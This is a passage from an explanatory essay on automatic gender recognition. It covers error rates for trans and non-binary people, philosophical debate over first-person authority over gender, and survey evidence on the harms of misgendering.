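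A bigger problem is that people who tag their selfies #transman may not be typical of trans men. Some captions described restarting testosterone after a break, or distress about the person's body that week. People who post like this may be earlier in transition than trans men who never use the hashtag, and strangers may be less likely to see them as men. In that case the audit overstates the error rate for trans men in general. But it could also understate the rate in everyday use, because these were clear pictures that people had chosen to publish, and a camera behind a mall directory gets much worse ones. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

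The before-and-after photographs of surgery patients already suggested that the error rate varies greatly between trans people. *Facial Feminization Surgery*, a review, describes a similar study in which neural networks misclassified about half of the trans women's photographs from before surgery and got 97% right afterwards. These patients had sought surgery on their faces, so the error rate before surgery is unlikely to be typical. In another study in the review, members of the public also misgendered trans women nearly half the time, even though the women used hormones, make-up and feminine hairstyles. A single error rate for trans people therefore averages over some whom the software almost never misgenders and others whom it misgenders about half the time.

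Scheuerman and colleagues did not record skin tone, so their data don't show how accurately the services classified dark-skinned trans women. Given the results of Gender Shades, accuracy for this group may well have been lower than the 87% average for trans women.

The audit also looked at image labelling, in which a service lists what it detects in a picture. These labels could be gendered even without a gender classifier. Google's labels for a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick included "lady". Microsoft's gender classifier correctly labelled a muscular trans man in glasses as male, but its labelling feature returned both "man" and "woman" for the same picture.

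### Why the average barely moves

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera. Of these, 9,900 are cis, and the software classifies 98% of them correctly. The other 100 are trans men and women, and it classifies 70% of them correctly, roughly the 2019 figure for trans men.

- Errors on cis people: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- Errors on trans people: 100 × 0.30 = 30
- Overall accuracy: (10,000 − 228) / 10,000 = 97.7%

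Overall accuracy would have been 98% if everyone had been cis. Including trans people lowers it by only about 0.3 percentage points, even though they are fifteen times as likely as cis people to be mislabelled (30% against 2%). A group lowers the average by its share of the crowd multiplied by the gap in accuracy, which for trans people here is 1% × 28 points, or 0.28 points. Darker-skinned women lowered the averages in Gender Shades much more because they were 21% of the faces.

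A developer who looks only at overall accuracy has little reason to focus on errors for trans people. Making the software as accurate for trans people as for cis people would remove 28 errors, while raising its accuracy for cis people from 98% to 98.3% would remove about 30, and pictures of cis people are much easier to get.

In this crowd, 198 of the 228 people with a wrong label (87%) are cis, like Tom, the long-haired man. But trans people are more likely than cis people to get a wrong label. Arguments about AGR often go wrong by using one of these facts to dismiss the other.

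Suppose that 50 of the 9,900 are non-binary, like Robin. The software is wrong about all 50. It also makes 197 errors on the remaining 9,850 cis people and 30 on the trans men and women, so the total is 277 and the accuracy is 97.2%. A company can still advertise 97% accuracy for a product that is wrong about every non-binary person. If the test set has no non-binary people in it, or if someone else labeled them "male" or "female", the measured accuracy does not count these errors.

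The calculation assumes that each person is classified once. For someone classified every day, the risk also depends on whether the software keeps mislabelling the same people. If it always mislabels the same 30 out of 100 trans people, the other 70 are never mislabelled. If instead each trans person has an independent 30% chance of a wrong label on every visit, 83% of them will have been mislabelled at least once after five visits. The real pattern must lie somewhere in between, because a person's face changes little from day to day while the lighting varies. The 2019 audit scored single pictures, so it didn't measure how often errors repeat for the same person.

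Switching products also changes who gets the wrong label. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Microsoft's service misclassified 440 pictures of African-American men. The other two classifiers made many more errors overall, yet all three misclassified only 169 of those pictures.

### What researchers have tested since

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 audit. In 2025, Quaresmini and Zanotti reprinted its accuracy figures for trans people. Companies update these services often, so the table above describes software from seven years ago, and it is unknown whether today's versions classify trans men more or less accurately.

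The test could be repeated on at least some of the commercial systems. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) lists Face++ among the tools that return a gender for any uploaded picture. Amazon's and Clarifai's systems still did so for *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), which compared their accuracy on people with and without Down syndrome. Amazon's accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower for people with the syndrome, and Clarifai's was about 4 points lower. All of Amazon's errors in that group were men labelled as women, the same lean towards "female" as in 2019.

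The Down syndrome study also shows a drawback of strict thresholds. Counting only predictions with at least 99% confidence widened the gaps to 24 and 15 points, probably because the services were less often that confident about people with Down syndrome. Buolamwini and Gebru had seen something similar in IBM's scores, which were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A high threshold replaces wrong labels with missing ones, largely for the same people.

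One obstacle to a new audit is the shortage of pictures of people who have stated their own gender. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), which tested whether services find faces at all, used a dataset of people who had stated theirs, but only two had chosen a gender other than male or female. Much larger collections rely on software instead. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to label the perceived gender of people in a huge public set of captioned images. They trained it on labels that several vision-language models agreed on, because any one model's labels depended too much on its quirks. The researchers note that the classifier's labels, "male" and "female", do not cover non-binary people.

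Tests of the vision-language models have the same limit. Xiang and colleagues measured errors in 2026 against perceived, binary labels. When the six models wrote captions for everyday photographs, their error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points, partly because a caption that avoided gender counted as correct. Some gaps were much larger when the models were given a picture of two people and a phrase with a pronoun, like "the doctor and his/her patient". MiniCPM's error rate was 45 points higher for women, while that of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision was 36 points higher for men. A single figure can't describe how AI models in general do at this task, because the gaps are large and run in opposite directions.

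Ambiguous pictures come closer to the question, though they don't show trans people. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four models on faceless figures in 15 occupations, including the firefighters and hairdressers that were all or nearly all labelled male. The models labelled between 98% and 100% of the waiters male, although about 70% of American waiters are women. Make-up artists were the only occupation they consistently labelled female. The researchers also checked whether the models' internal representations of each picture were closer to words like "mother" or "father". For babysitters, the representations were closer to the female words, but the models still answered "male". These results can't be turned into an error rate, because the faceless figures have no correct gender. They suggest that a model forced to choose when a picture gives little indication of gender will usually answer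 "male", which would affect women more than men.

There is very little evidence on how often systems are wrong about androgynous faces. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) includes a pilot in which researchers edited photographs to produce 36 androgynous faces, 36 faces of men and 36 of women. To look for stereotypes, they asked multiple-choice questions about the people's education, and got usable answers for 33 of the androgynous faces and all the others. They did not test whether a model gets anyone's gender right, and they say the pilot concerns how people look, not how they identify.

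In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, to classify people in pictures as male or female. They kept the pictures the same and varied whether the user claimed to be male, female, non-binary or transgender. They were studying when the model refuses to answer, not whom it misclassifies when it does answer.

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used a general vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, to label people in AI-generated images as "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear/cannot tell". Out of 5,675,715 people, the model labelled 332 "nonbinary", or about one in 17,000. To see whether there were non-binary people in the images where the model had found nobody with a recognisable gender, the researchers checked a sample. They found blurred or distant figures, infants, covered faces and non-human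 creatures. Since the people in the images don't exist, nobody can say how many should have been labelled "nonbinary".

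## Who has authority over a person's gender

An error rate needs a right answer to compare each label with. The 2019 audit took its right answers from the hashtags people had chosen for themselves, and so gave them the last word on their own gender. For many critics of AGR, who gets that last word matters more than accuracy. They object that the software bypasses the one person entitled to settle the question, and they would object even if it were nearly always right. Their argument has three premises:

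1. A person's own statement should settle how others categorise their gender.
2. AGR categorises people without that statement.
3. The people who use the output treat it as settling the matter.

If all three premises are true, AGR overrides a person's authority over their own gender. The first is a moral claim, and philosophers disagree about it. Whether the other two are true depends on how a system works and what its operator does with the result.

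### First-person authority

The usual source for the first premise is the American philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher, who argues in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009) that trans politics should start from the principle that trans people have first-person authority over their own gender. Philosophers also use the term for people's statements about their own minds. If Robin says "I'm sad", a friend who answers "no, you're not" has usually overstepped, whereas the friend could check "I'm tall" by measuring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Trans Issues*, which Bettcher also wrote, "I'm a woman" works like "I'm sad" in the trans communities she describes.

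The friend might have to defer to Robin for two different reasons. One is that Robin knows best, which philosophers call epistemic authority. The other is that people owe Robin's statement respect, regardless of how well Robin knows the facts. Rea (2022), in *Gender as a Self-Conferred Identity*, defines this ethical authority to mean that it is wrong for others to attribute to you a different gender from the one you attribute to yourself.

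Bettcher argues that people have ethical authority over their own gender. Someone who sincerely says "I'm a woman" takes public responsibility for an answer to the question "Who am I, really?", and nobody else can do that for her. *Bedrock Gender* contrasts this with the question "What am I?", which asks for a description. As Woollard (2026) explains in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, Bettcher doesn't base this authority on superior knowledge because many trans people are wrong about their own gender for part of their lives, and other trans people often notice before they do.

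Respectful behaviour may not be enough, though. Woollard discusses two cases invented by the philosopher Gus Turyn. Dana believes that nobody is really non-binary and privately thinks Chris is a man, but calls Chris "they" all evening to avoid giving offence. Evan treats Fatima, a trans woman, as a woman, but counts her word about her gender as weak evidence when he would take a cis person's word as decisive. Chris and Fatima would have reason to be hurt if they found out, although nobody had behaved badly towards them. A person who thinks a gender claim is false may resent a duty to go along with it, and would resent a duty to believe it even more.

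Woollard therefore defends a stronger view, on which claiming a gender is an act of taking on a category, and a successful claim makes itself true. Others can rarely have good evidence that such a claim has failed, because they would need to know how the person understands their whole life. But someone who claims to "identify as an attack helicopter" to mock trans people has not made a gender claim at all. Woollard also doubts defence lawyers' statement that the person who killed five people at a queer nightclub in Colorado Springs in 2022 was non-binary.

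Ozturk (2017), in *The Negotiative Theory of Gender Identity and the Limits of First-Person Authority*, argues that epistemic authority credits people with unrealistic reliability about themselves, and that ethical authority demands too much of everyone else. The first objection works against the view that people cannot be wrong about their gender, but the case against AGR doesn't depend on that view. It requires only that Robin be a better source about Robin's gender than a classifier that has one picture of Robin's face and learned from strangers' judgements of other faces.

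The second objection has much more force between people than it does for a company. Dana can reasonably ask how much control others should have over what she believes, but a mall that leaves Robin's gender blank loses only a data point and does not have to change any belief. Software has no beliefs, so it cannot wrong Robin in the way Dana wrongs Chris. If there is a similar wrong here, the people responsible are those who decided that the system did not need Robin's own account.

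By Rea's definition, a system that correctly labels Leila "female" respects her ethical authority, because it attributes the same gender to her as she does. Woollard's account is stricter: until a person claims a gender, others can justifiably believe at most that it would make sense for them to claim it. That gives some support to Keyes's view that the software assigns Leila a gender even when it gets hers right. But this is a weak practical complaint, because Leila would have to object to a description she agrees with. She may have a better complaint about being classified without her consent.

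### Identity, social position or sex

Whether a person's statement can settle their gender depends on what gender is, and on one influential feminist account it can't. Sally Haslanger proposed that feminists use "woman" for someone whom others subordinate because they presume that she is female. Under this definition, a trans woman whom everyone presumes to be male would not count as a woman, whatever she says, and a trans man whom everyone presumes to be female would count as one.

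The philosopher Katharine Jenkins considered this result a serious fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her solution was to use two concepts of gender and treat them as equally important. Gender as class is the social position that others put a person in. Gender as identity is an internal "map" that guides a person through the social world of people in one of those positions. A woman who refuses to shave her legs still has such a map if she experiences the rule about shaving as applying to her.

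Critics point out that some trans women may have no such map before they start living as women, so Jenkins's account could exclude people it was meant to include. Having a map is also different from saying one has it. Rea reads both Jenkins and Bettcher as claiming only ethical authority for people's statements about their gender.

Of Jenkins's two concepts of gender, AGR cannot detect identity directly but comes closer to detecting social position, because strangers assign positions largely by appearance. Classifiers can also help create these positions. A shop that offered worse terms to everyone its cameras labelled "female" would be putting Leila in a woman's position, whatever she said about her gender. Researchers who study discrimination need to know about such positions, so for some purposes a person's own word cannot settle how others categorise them.

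Other philosophers hold that "woman" and "man" name sexes. Alex Byrne, in *Are Women Adult Human Females?*, argues that someone is a woman if and only if she is an adult human female. One of his arguments is that English has words for the adult females of other species, such as "doe", "mare" and "hen", so it would be astonishing if it had none for our own, and "woman" is the only candidate. Another is that we know Mitochondrial Eve, the most recent woman from whom everyone alive descends through an unbroken line of mothers, was a woman even though we know nothing about her opinions or how she lived.

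Byrne also discusses the writer Norah Vincent, who lived as a man for a book about men's lives. Vincent did not become a man, and she would have been wrong if she had come to believe that her performance had made her one. Her case is a good argument against the idea that acting like a man makes someone a man. It is a weaker argument against Woollard, because being wrong about what a disguise has done is different from sincerely taking on a category.

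Byrne advises caution about testimony from people who are heavily invested in what they say, and quotes several trans women who do not think that they, or trans women in general, are simply women. Their disagreement is a problem for anyone who cites trans women's testimony as proof that all trans women are women. It is less of a problem for first-person authority, which gives each trans woman final authority only about herself.

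Kathleen Stock, a gender-critical feminist, agrees with Byrne about the ordinary meaning of "woman". Gender-critical feminists hold that attention to gender obscures the oppression of women on the basis of sex, and they typically reject trans people's claims about their own gender. According to Bettcher's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stock argues that feminists should not change the word's meaning because sex matters in medicine and in social barriers connected with pregnancy, so a change would lose valuable information. Bettcher replies that the words "cis" and "trans" could preserve that information. She is not a neutral reporter, since she and Stock had argued in public. During that argument, Bettcher wrote in *When Tables Speak* (2018) that she would welcome a genuine conversation with gender-critical feminists.

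Critics dispute both Byrne's conclusion and the inferences people draw from it. In *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, Dembroff disputes the claim that "woman" cannot also name a social category. The word may have several meanings, or a meaning that varies with context, so a doctor and a women's book club could use it differently without either being wrong. In *Deflating Byrne's "Are Women Adult Human Females?"*, Heartsilver (2021) argues that Byrne's case gives no reason to doubt that trans women are women. Byrne (2022) replied to Heartsilver's objections in *The Female of the Species*, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

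People who think that gender words name sexes have their own reason not to let a face classifier make the final decision about a person's gender. If Byrne is right, neither Robin's statement nor Robin's face settles whether Robin is a man or a woman. Byrne imagines people born without sex chromosomes, ovaries or testes who look and behave just like females, and concludes that they are not female, because looking female is not enough. A face classifier would label them "female". It would also label Leila "female", which is wrong on Byrne's view. Stock wants changing rooms separated by sex, but a face classifier at the door could let Leila into the women's room and turn away a cis woman with cropped hair.

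Byrne's imagined people also show that readers can accept the first premise without agreeing on what a woman is. In Byrne's view, these imagined people are not female and may well not be women, but others should treat them as women in nearly every situation, and only an "obtuse moralistic pedant" would keep them out of a women-only space. Byrne does not extend this argument to trans women, but does write that society should accept them and let them live in peace and dignity. But what someone is and how others should treat them are separate questions. A person could agree with Byrne about the word "woman" and still think a shopping mall should take Robin's word.

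The first premise is therefore most defensible when limited to everyday dealings where sex makes no practical difference. In those dealings, others should go by what a person says. This version allows for a doctor who needs to know about Robin's body and a researcher who needs to know how strangers see Leila. It still covers mall directories and snack machines, which don't need either kind of information about an individual customer.

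### A system could ask first

The classifiers described so far do not use a person's own statement about their gender even when one exists, as with the Instagram user who had asked not to be called "she" or "her". A developer could change this by adding a question about gender.

Quaresmini and Zanotti designed a system that shows users the gender it predicts for them and prompts them to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary" if the prediction is wrong. The user's answer overrides the prediction. If the user types nothing within five seconds, the system confirms the prediction.

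This gives Robin the final say only if Robin sees the label in time and chooses to correct it. If someone misses the label, the record looks the same as if they had agreed with it. Quaresmini and Zanotti accept that their method is realistic only on devices like smartphones, in apps such as social media and online shops. It would not have worked with the hidden cameras in the Canadian malls. They also acknowledge that it may be unjust to leave the work of correction to the people the software misgenders.

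They raise the objection that a system could simply ask people their gender. They reply that fairness matters more than speed or automation, and that users who agree to share their corrections could help build better datasets. This explains why a system that guesses should also ask, but it gives little reason to guess at all. If the system asked first, the answer would make both the prediction and the camera unnecessary. The second premise is therefore hard to avoid through design, because a system that waits for a person's statement and uses it does the same job as a form.

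Asking people their gender can also cause problems. Robin may not want to tell a shop, and a trans person who is not out may have to choose between revealing something private and giving a false answer. Woollard describes Bettcher's later work as treating some statements of gender as a way of declining to share more. In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed a trans technologist who thought the only real reason to establish someone's gender was to use the right pronouns. On that view, a shop has no reason to ask customers their gender for a display that never uses gendered pronouns.

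### When a guess counts as an answer

Robin's first result was a 59% probability of "male". A developer can fairly call that a guess, and guessing someone's gender doesn't deny their authority over it if their own answer overrides the guess. The bus driver who calls Robin "sir" and apologises when corrected has accepted Robin's authority, despite guessing wrong.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what happens after the guess. In the Canadian malls, the label was an estimate about the audience, and there is no sign that it changed how anyone treated Robin. The system may have counted Robin under the wrong gender, and it had no category for non-binary visitors, but those are flaws in the statistics. The perfume dispenser acted on its guess, but only for the moment it took to release a scent. Quaresmini and Zanotti give the example of an online clothes shop that sends a trans woman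 straight to the men's section. She can easily correct this if the shop lets her change the label, but otherwise it will keep happening. If the label controls a door, the guess determines whether a person can enter.

A guess can also come to be treated as fact without anyone deciding that it should. Some services return no confidence score, and a customer's database may not keep the scores that others return. The entry "gender: male" looks the same whether the software's confidence was 51% or 99%, or Robin filled in the form. An employee who opens the record a year later has no reason to treat the entry as provisional.

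The argument from self-identification is therefore strong against systems that act on a gender label or store it as a fact about a person. Critics who also object to counting people by gender without keeping individual labels need other grounds, such as consent, because the argument is weak in that case.

### People do it too

People routinely guess others' gender from their faces and seldom ask. If guessing from appearance overrides a person's authority over their own gender, then every cashier who calls a customer "madam" has overridden it too, and it seems odd to single out software.

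People often misgender others, and AGR adds to this existing problem. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a survey in which 59% of non-binary respondents said others misgendered them daily, and another 30% said weekly or monthly. Among trans men and women, 25% said daily. Several of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees said strangers never got their gender right.

The usual reply is that being misgendered by a machine is worse than being misgendered by a person. Hamidi and colleagues asked 13 trans people, three of whom worked in technology, to compare the two, using scenarios from marketing, security and robotics. Seven thought misgendering by a machine would be worse, three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better. The volunteers were few and mostly judged imagined situations, so the split is weak evidence of what trans people in general think, and the reasons they gave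 are more useful.

One person who expected being misgendered by a machine to be worse explained that there are "people you can correct". Others thought that a computer's classification would feel more objective, and therefore more damning, than a stranger's impression. Those who expected no difference pointed out that people design the machines and are responsible for them. Two of those who preferred the machine said they would think less of its designers. A classifier's score reflects human judgements of other faces, so better information could remove the impression that it is objective. Machines and people do differ in how they can be corrected, but that difference needs qualifying.

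People can revise their guesses about someone's gender in conversation, but many guesses are never voiced. A passer-by may take someone for a man and walk on without saying anything. Human review can also make things worse. In the Australian dispute over the women-only app Giggle, the software accepted a trans woman, Roxanne Tickle, and a human reviewer later reversed the decision. Software could also allow corrections, as the five-second design shows, so the lack of a way to correct it is a fault of particular products.

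A passer-by and a machine can both guess a person's gender silently, but the passer-by's guess usually leaves no record, while a system can store its guess without telling anyone, as the Waterloo snack machines did. Some people also record their guesses, like a receptionist who ticks "M" on a visitor's form without asking. The visitor has the same complaint against the receptionist as against the software, so the comparison with human behaviour does not excuse either of them.

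Classifiers differ more clearly from people in scale. Robin's bus driver and cashier disagree about Robin's gender, and each makes one remark. A company that installs the same classifier in twelve malls applies the same weights to Robin's face in all of them, so if the classifier tends to misread Robin's face in one mall, it will tend to do so in the others. Robin could face the same error many times, although nobody has measured how often that happens.

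Contesting the result is also harder. Robin can answer the cashier on the spot, but to challenge a classifier, Robin would have to know that it exists, find out who operates it and persuade them to change a record. The University of Waterloo did not know what its own snack machines recorded, so it could not have told a student who asked.

The comparison with people therefore refutes the broadest version of the argument, that any guess from appearance wrongs the person. It does not refute the complaint against guesses that someone stores or acts on and that the person has no practical way to replace. Machines also differ from people in a way that favours the critics. As one interviewee in the study by Hamidi and colleagues observed, machines do not grow up in a society that teaches them to sort people by gender, so they do it only because somebody programmed them to. A cashier may be unable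 to look at Robin without forming an impression, but a developer can leave the classifier out, as Google did when its image service began to return "person".

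## Misgendering as a harm

Accepting that Robin has the final say over Robin's gender leaves open what harm a wrong label does. Critics of AGR usually cite research on trans people's mental health as evidence that misgendering harms people. But a wrong label can harm someone in several ways, and most of that research concerns only one.

### What counts as misgendering

In everyday speech, misgendering usually means something like calling a trans woman "he". Kapusta (2016), writing mainly about trans women in *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability*, applies the word more broadly, to any use of gender terms that excludes trans women from the category of women or ranks women in a way that leaves trans women at the margins.

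The wider definition suits AGR because classifiers rarely use pronouns. A shop that lists Leila as "male" in its records excludes her from the category of women even if every employee calls her "she". Under this definition, someone who calls Leila "she" out of kindness but maintains that she is really a man still misgenders her. The part about ranking could also apply to confidence scores. A score of 54% describes how sure the software is, not how much of a woman somebody is, but a screen that showed "female, 54%" over Leila's face and "female, 99%" over her neighbour's would look very much like a ranking.

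Misgendering doesn't have to be hostile. Kapusta imagines Laura, a trans woman of about 55 whose appearance has barely changed with hormones. When she goes for a prostate examination, her doctor calls her a man because, in medical usage, men are the people with prostates. Kapusta accepts that the doctor knows more medicine than Laura does. But Laura's objection still stands, because it concerns who she is, not which organs she has, and the doctor can discuss her prostate without calling her a man. A developer who says that "male" only describes a brow and a jaw is making the same argument as the doctor, with less excuse, since there is no medical reason to classify people in a shopping mall.

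A simpler definition of misgendering is attributing to a person a gender they do not identify with. It leaves out ranking, but it covers everyone, Robin and Tom as well as Leila.

Kapusta describes psychological, moral and political harms of misgendering, but explicitly assumes that they occur. The paper is useful for identifying possible harms, but evidence that they happen has to come from other sources.

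### Four injuries

For judging a camera, it helps to sort the injuries by what has to happen before anyone suffers them.

| Injury | Example | Must the person learn of the label? | Who else must be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Leila sees "male" under her picture | Yes | Nobody |
| Exposure as trans | A visitor badge with "male" on it tells Leila's colleagues that she is trans | No | Someone who connects the label with her |
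| Practical loss | An app offers a discount only to customers labelled "female", and mislabels Leila | No | A business that acts on the label |
| The message that a gender does not exist | A count of passers-by has room only for men and women | No | Anyone who relies on the count |

Only distress depends on the person finding out that they were misgendered, and not always, since people who know that cameras may be sorting them can worry about it without ever seeing a label.

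Misgendering can expose a person only if someone else witnesses it. The closest evidence on this harm comes from identity documents, which can also show a stranger a name, a face and a conflicting gender. In Xtra Magazine's *Proper IDs could improve mental health for trans people*, the researcher Ayden Scheim said that a third of participants in one Canadian study had had a bad experience showing ID that did not match their name and gender. Scheim added that fear of such experiences can put people off using essential services.

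Practical loss can be hard to notice. The trans woman in Kapusta's example, who cannot change the "male" on her driving licence, knows why she keeps having to explain herself to police officers and insurers, but Leila may never find out that the app had a discount.

The last injury is hermeneutical injustice, an idea Kapusta borrows from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Someone suffers it when others fail to understand an important part of their life because people like them had no say in the terms used to describe it. *Describing Non-Binary People’s Encounters with the Healthcare System* is based on 2022 interviews with 21 non-binary people in Catalonia, and one of its two main themes is "I do not exist for the health system". Those interviews were about medical care, but a gender count with only two categories also leaves out non-binary people.

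### Survey evidence on distress

Most studies compare how often trans people say others misgender them with their answers to questionnaires about mood or mental health. They therefore measure distress associated with misgendering by people rather than by software.

The psychologist K. A. McLemore published some of the early work. In two online studies from 2015, with 115 and 134 participants, misgendering was associated with more negative feelings, a weaker sense of authenticity and a stronger sense of stigma. It was also associated with lower self-esteem about appearance but higher social self-esteem, and with a gender identity that was less coherent but more important to the person. In a second paper, from 2018, more frequent misgendering was associated with more depression and stress but not with more anxiety. According to *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people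 in Canada* (Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the 2018 paper did not control for other differences between the participants.

Jacobsen and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,091 non-binary participants in a 2019 survey of trans and non-binary people aged 14 and over. The figure of 59% misgendered daily comes from this survey. Of those who were misgendered at least once a year, 58% said it left them very or quite upset, 25% were neutral, and 17% were not that upset or not upset at all. Only 13% corrected people most or all of the time.

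The table shows how anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 20, varied with the frequency of misgendering. The adjusted figures account for age, income, race, disability, medical transition, social support and several other factors. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how precise each estimate is.

| How often misgendered | People | Average anxiety | Difference from "daily" | Difference after adjustment |
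|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 642 | 11.10 | | |
| Weekly or monthly | 331 | 10.30 | −0.80 | −0.56 (−1.06 to −0.05) |
| Yearly or less | 118 | 9.44 | −1.66 | −0.73 (−1.58 to 0.13) |

The adjusted difference of 0.56 points is small, about 0.15 standard deviations. On a 30-point depression scale, people who were rarely misgendered scored 2.4 points lower before adjustment but only 0.4 points lower afterwards, with an interval from 2.0 lower to 1.1 higher. That interval is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one. Trans PULSE Canada's *Impact of Misgendering on Non Binary Peoples Health and Wellbeing in Canada* (2022), a set of conference slides on the same survey, reports only "some evidence" that less misgendering is associated with better mental health.

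Jacobsen and colleagues found the weak results surprising, given how many participants said that misgendering upset them. They suggest that the distress may be intense but short. Another possibility is that depression was too common across the whole group for misgendering to explain much of the variation. The average depression score was 15.2, and the usual screening threshold is 10.

### What the correlations can and cannot show

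In these studies, people who are misgendered more often tend to report somewhat worse mental health, but the studies do not establish that misgendering is the cause. In the Canadian survey, 84% of participants who always had to change their name or pronoun depending on the setting were misgendered daily, compared with 24% of those who never had to. A hostile family or workplace could make someone anxious directly and also make them hide their gender, which leads to more misgendering. Anxiety might also increase reported misgendering, if anxious people conceal their gender more or remember more incidents.

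Statistical adjustment helps only with the factors that researchers measured, and it can remove part of the effect they are trying to estimate. The Canadian team adjusted for social support. If misgendering drives people away from their friends and the loneliness then makes them anxious, the adjustment hides part of the harm. So the true effect on anxiety could be smaller or larger than 0.56 points.

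Timing is another difficulty. Survey participants reported how often they were misgendered "in general" but reported their symptoms over the past week or two. The problem is worse in an American survey that Hamidi and colleagues cite, in which 41% of trans respondents had attempted suicide, compared with 56% of respondents who were regularly misgendered at work. Some of those attempts may have happened before the person took the job, and people who are misgendered at work may also face other mistreatment there.

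Comparing groups does not settle the matter either. Non-binary people in the Canadian survey were more than twice as likely as trans men and women to be misgendered daily. If the frequency of misgendering were the main cause of anxiety, non-binary people should be clearly more anxious. *Mental health of non-binary youth* pooled seven studies of young people and found a difference in anxiety between the two groups of only 0.12 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Non-binary young people reported more anxiety than cis young people, by 0.44 standard deviations. Perhaps misgendering matters less than other pressures that all trans people face, or perhaps trans men and women face additional pressures that bring their anxiety to a similar level.

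Most newer studies have the same design. *Associations between misgendering, invalidation, pride, community connectedness, and trauma among nonbinary adults* found that being misgendered and having one's gender dismissed were associated with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among 610 people in the United States and Canada. Johnson, Anderson and Steiner, in *Psychological Wellbeing of Trans and Nonbinary People Assigned Female at Birth*, linked not having one's gender recognized to anxiety and depression in a convenience sample of 81 people. Both studies collected data at a single point in time. Nobody appears to have followed the same people over time to see whether their mental health changes after they are misgendered more or less often. Jacobsen and colleagues recommend daily diaries, which could at least show whether people feel worse before or after an incident.

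### Evidence on machines

The survey findings may not apply to misgendering by software. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that misgendering by a relative or an employer may affect someone differently from misgendering by a stranger, and that deliberate misgendering may differ from accidental misgendering. Misgendering by a camera on a wall is most like accidental misgendering by a stranger.

Hamidi and colleagues' 13 interviews remain the most detailed source on what trans people expect from AGR. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook groups, professional contacts and fliers in community centres, and interviewed each by phone for 36 to 91 minutes. Participants were split over whether misgendering by a machine or by a person would be worse, but the two groups overlap. One of the three counted as preferring the machine also appears among those who thought a computer's verdict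 would be worse because it seems objective.

The interviewees' worries covered all four injuries. One technologist described misgendering as "death by a thousand paper cuts" and thought machines would add more. Another interviewee expected machines to increase dysphoria, the distress that some trans people feel when their body does not match their gender identity. That is plausible, since *Every Time I Get Gendered Male, I Feel a Pain* (2020) concluded that social context strongly affects dysphoria. Two people thought they would start judging themselves by the machine's standards of what a man or a woman looks like. One already wore longer clothes or leaned forward to hide their chest when people misgendered them.

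Others were afraid of exposure. A technologist mentioned that people outed by a system could lose their jobs or be attacked, and one man worried that software would flag trans people as frauds with false online identities. Several feared that systems would shut trans people out of places or services. One interviewee, speaking of the message about whose gender counts, said that trans people were "excluded from the direction of the future". None of the 13 could think of a benefit to the people being classified, although one technologist thought that more inclusive technology could be "empowering".

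Beretta, Voto and Rozera (2024), in *Decoding faces*, tried to fill a gap left by Hamidi and colleagues, who did not run a classifier on anyone. They built an online survey with a working classifier, trained on part of a set of 2,000 celebrity photographs, half labelled as men and half as women. Participants submitted a picture of their face and received a guess, "man" or "woman". They then said whether the guess was right, rated their discomfort from 1 to 10, and compared misgendering by machines with misgendering by people.

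This is a better design in principle, but the results are hard to use. Beretta and colleagues do not say in the text how many people took part or how strong any of the correlations were. They report that a substantial number of participants strongly agreed that being misgendered by a machine is worse, but those who agreed with this also tended to agree that it is better. The researchers take this as a sign of consistent views. It seems more likely that some participants agreed with whatever statement they were shown, or found the questions confusing.

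Two other problems make the survey difficult to interpret. The findings first link greater discomfort to making less effort to express one's gender through the face, but a later summary links it to making more effort. The classifier also did much better on its training pictures than on new ones, so it may have made more mistakes than a commercial product would. Beretta and colleagues fairly call their findings preliminary. A larger version of the experiment would be useful, with the number of participants and the discomfort scores reported separately for right and wrong guesses.

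### A billboard that keeps nothing

Suppose Robin is waiting for a bus next to a billboard with a camera. Its software labels Robin "male" and the screen switches to an advert for razors. A second later the system deletes the picture and the label, without counting Robin in any statistics. Robin is reading a message and doesn't look up. Nobody else at the stop knows that the billboard chooses adverts by gender.

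The software has misgendered Robin, but it is difficult to find an injury here. Robin is not distressed, and nobody has learned anything about Robin. Robin misses whatever advert would have appeared otherwise, which hardly matters unless it was for a job or a flat. No advertiser receives a report that omits non-binary people.

A person can be wronged without being injured. If a landlord lets himself into a tenant's flat, looks around and leaves everything as it was, the tenant has a complaint even if she never finds out. Robin may have a similar complaint about the camera. But Leila would have the same complaint if she stood there and the software correctly labelled her "female", so the complaint is about the lack of permission, not the mistake.

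Kapusta's test for philosophers' definitions of "woman" could support a stronger conclusion. A definition fails the test, from a trans standpoint, if its wide adoption by society would oppress or harm some trans women. By analogy, if every billboard, till and lift sorted people by face, Robin would run into the same two options all day and would soon notice. That is a good reason to object to the practice spreading, but it does not show that the first billboard injured Robin, because a practice can do harm once it is widespread without each instance doing harm.

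In a variation of this case, the screen displays the label. Leila is waiting with two colleagues who don't know that she is trans. In bad light the software misclassifies her, and "MALE" appears over her face in large letters. She and her colleagues both see it, and the colleagues now have a reason to look at her differently. If Robin were there instead, everyone at the stop would see a machine assign Robin one of two genders, neither of which is right.

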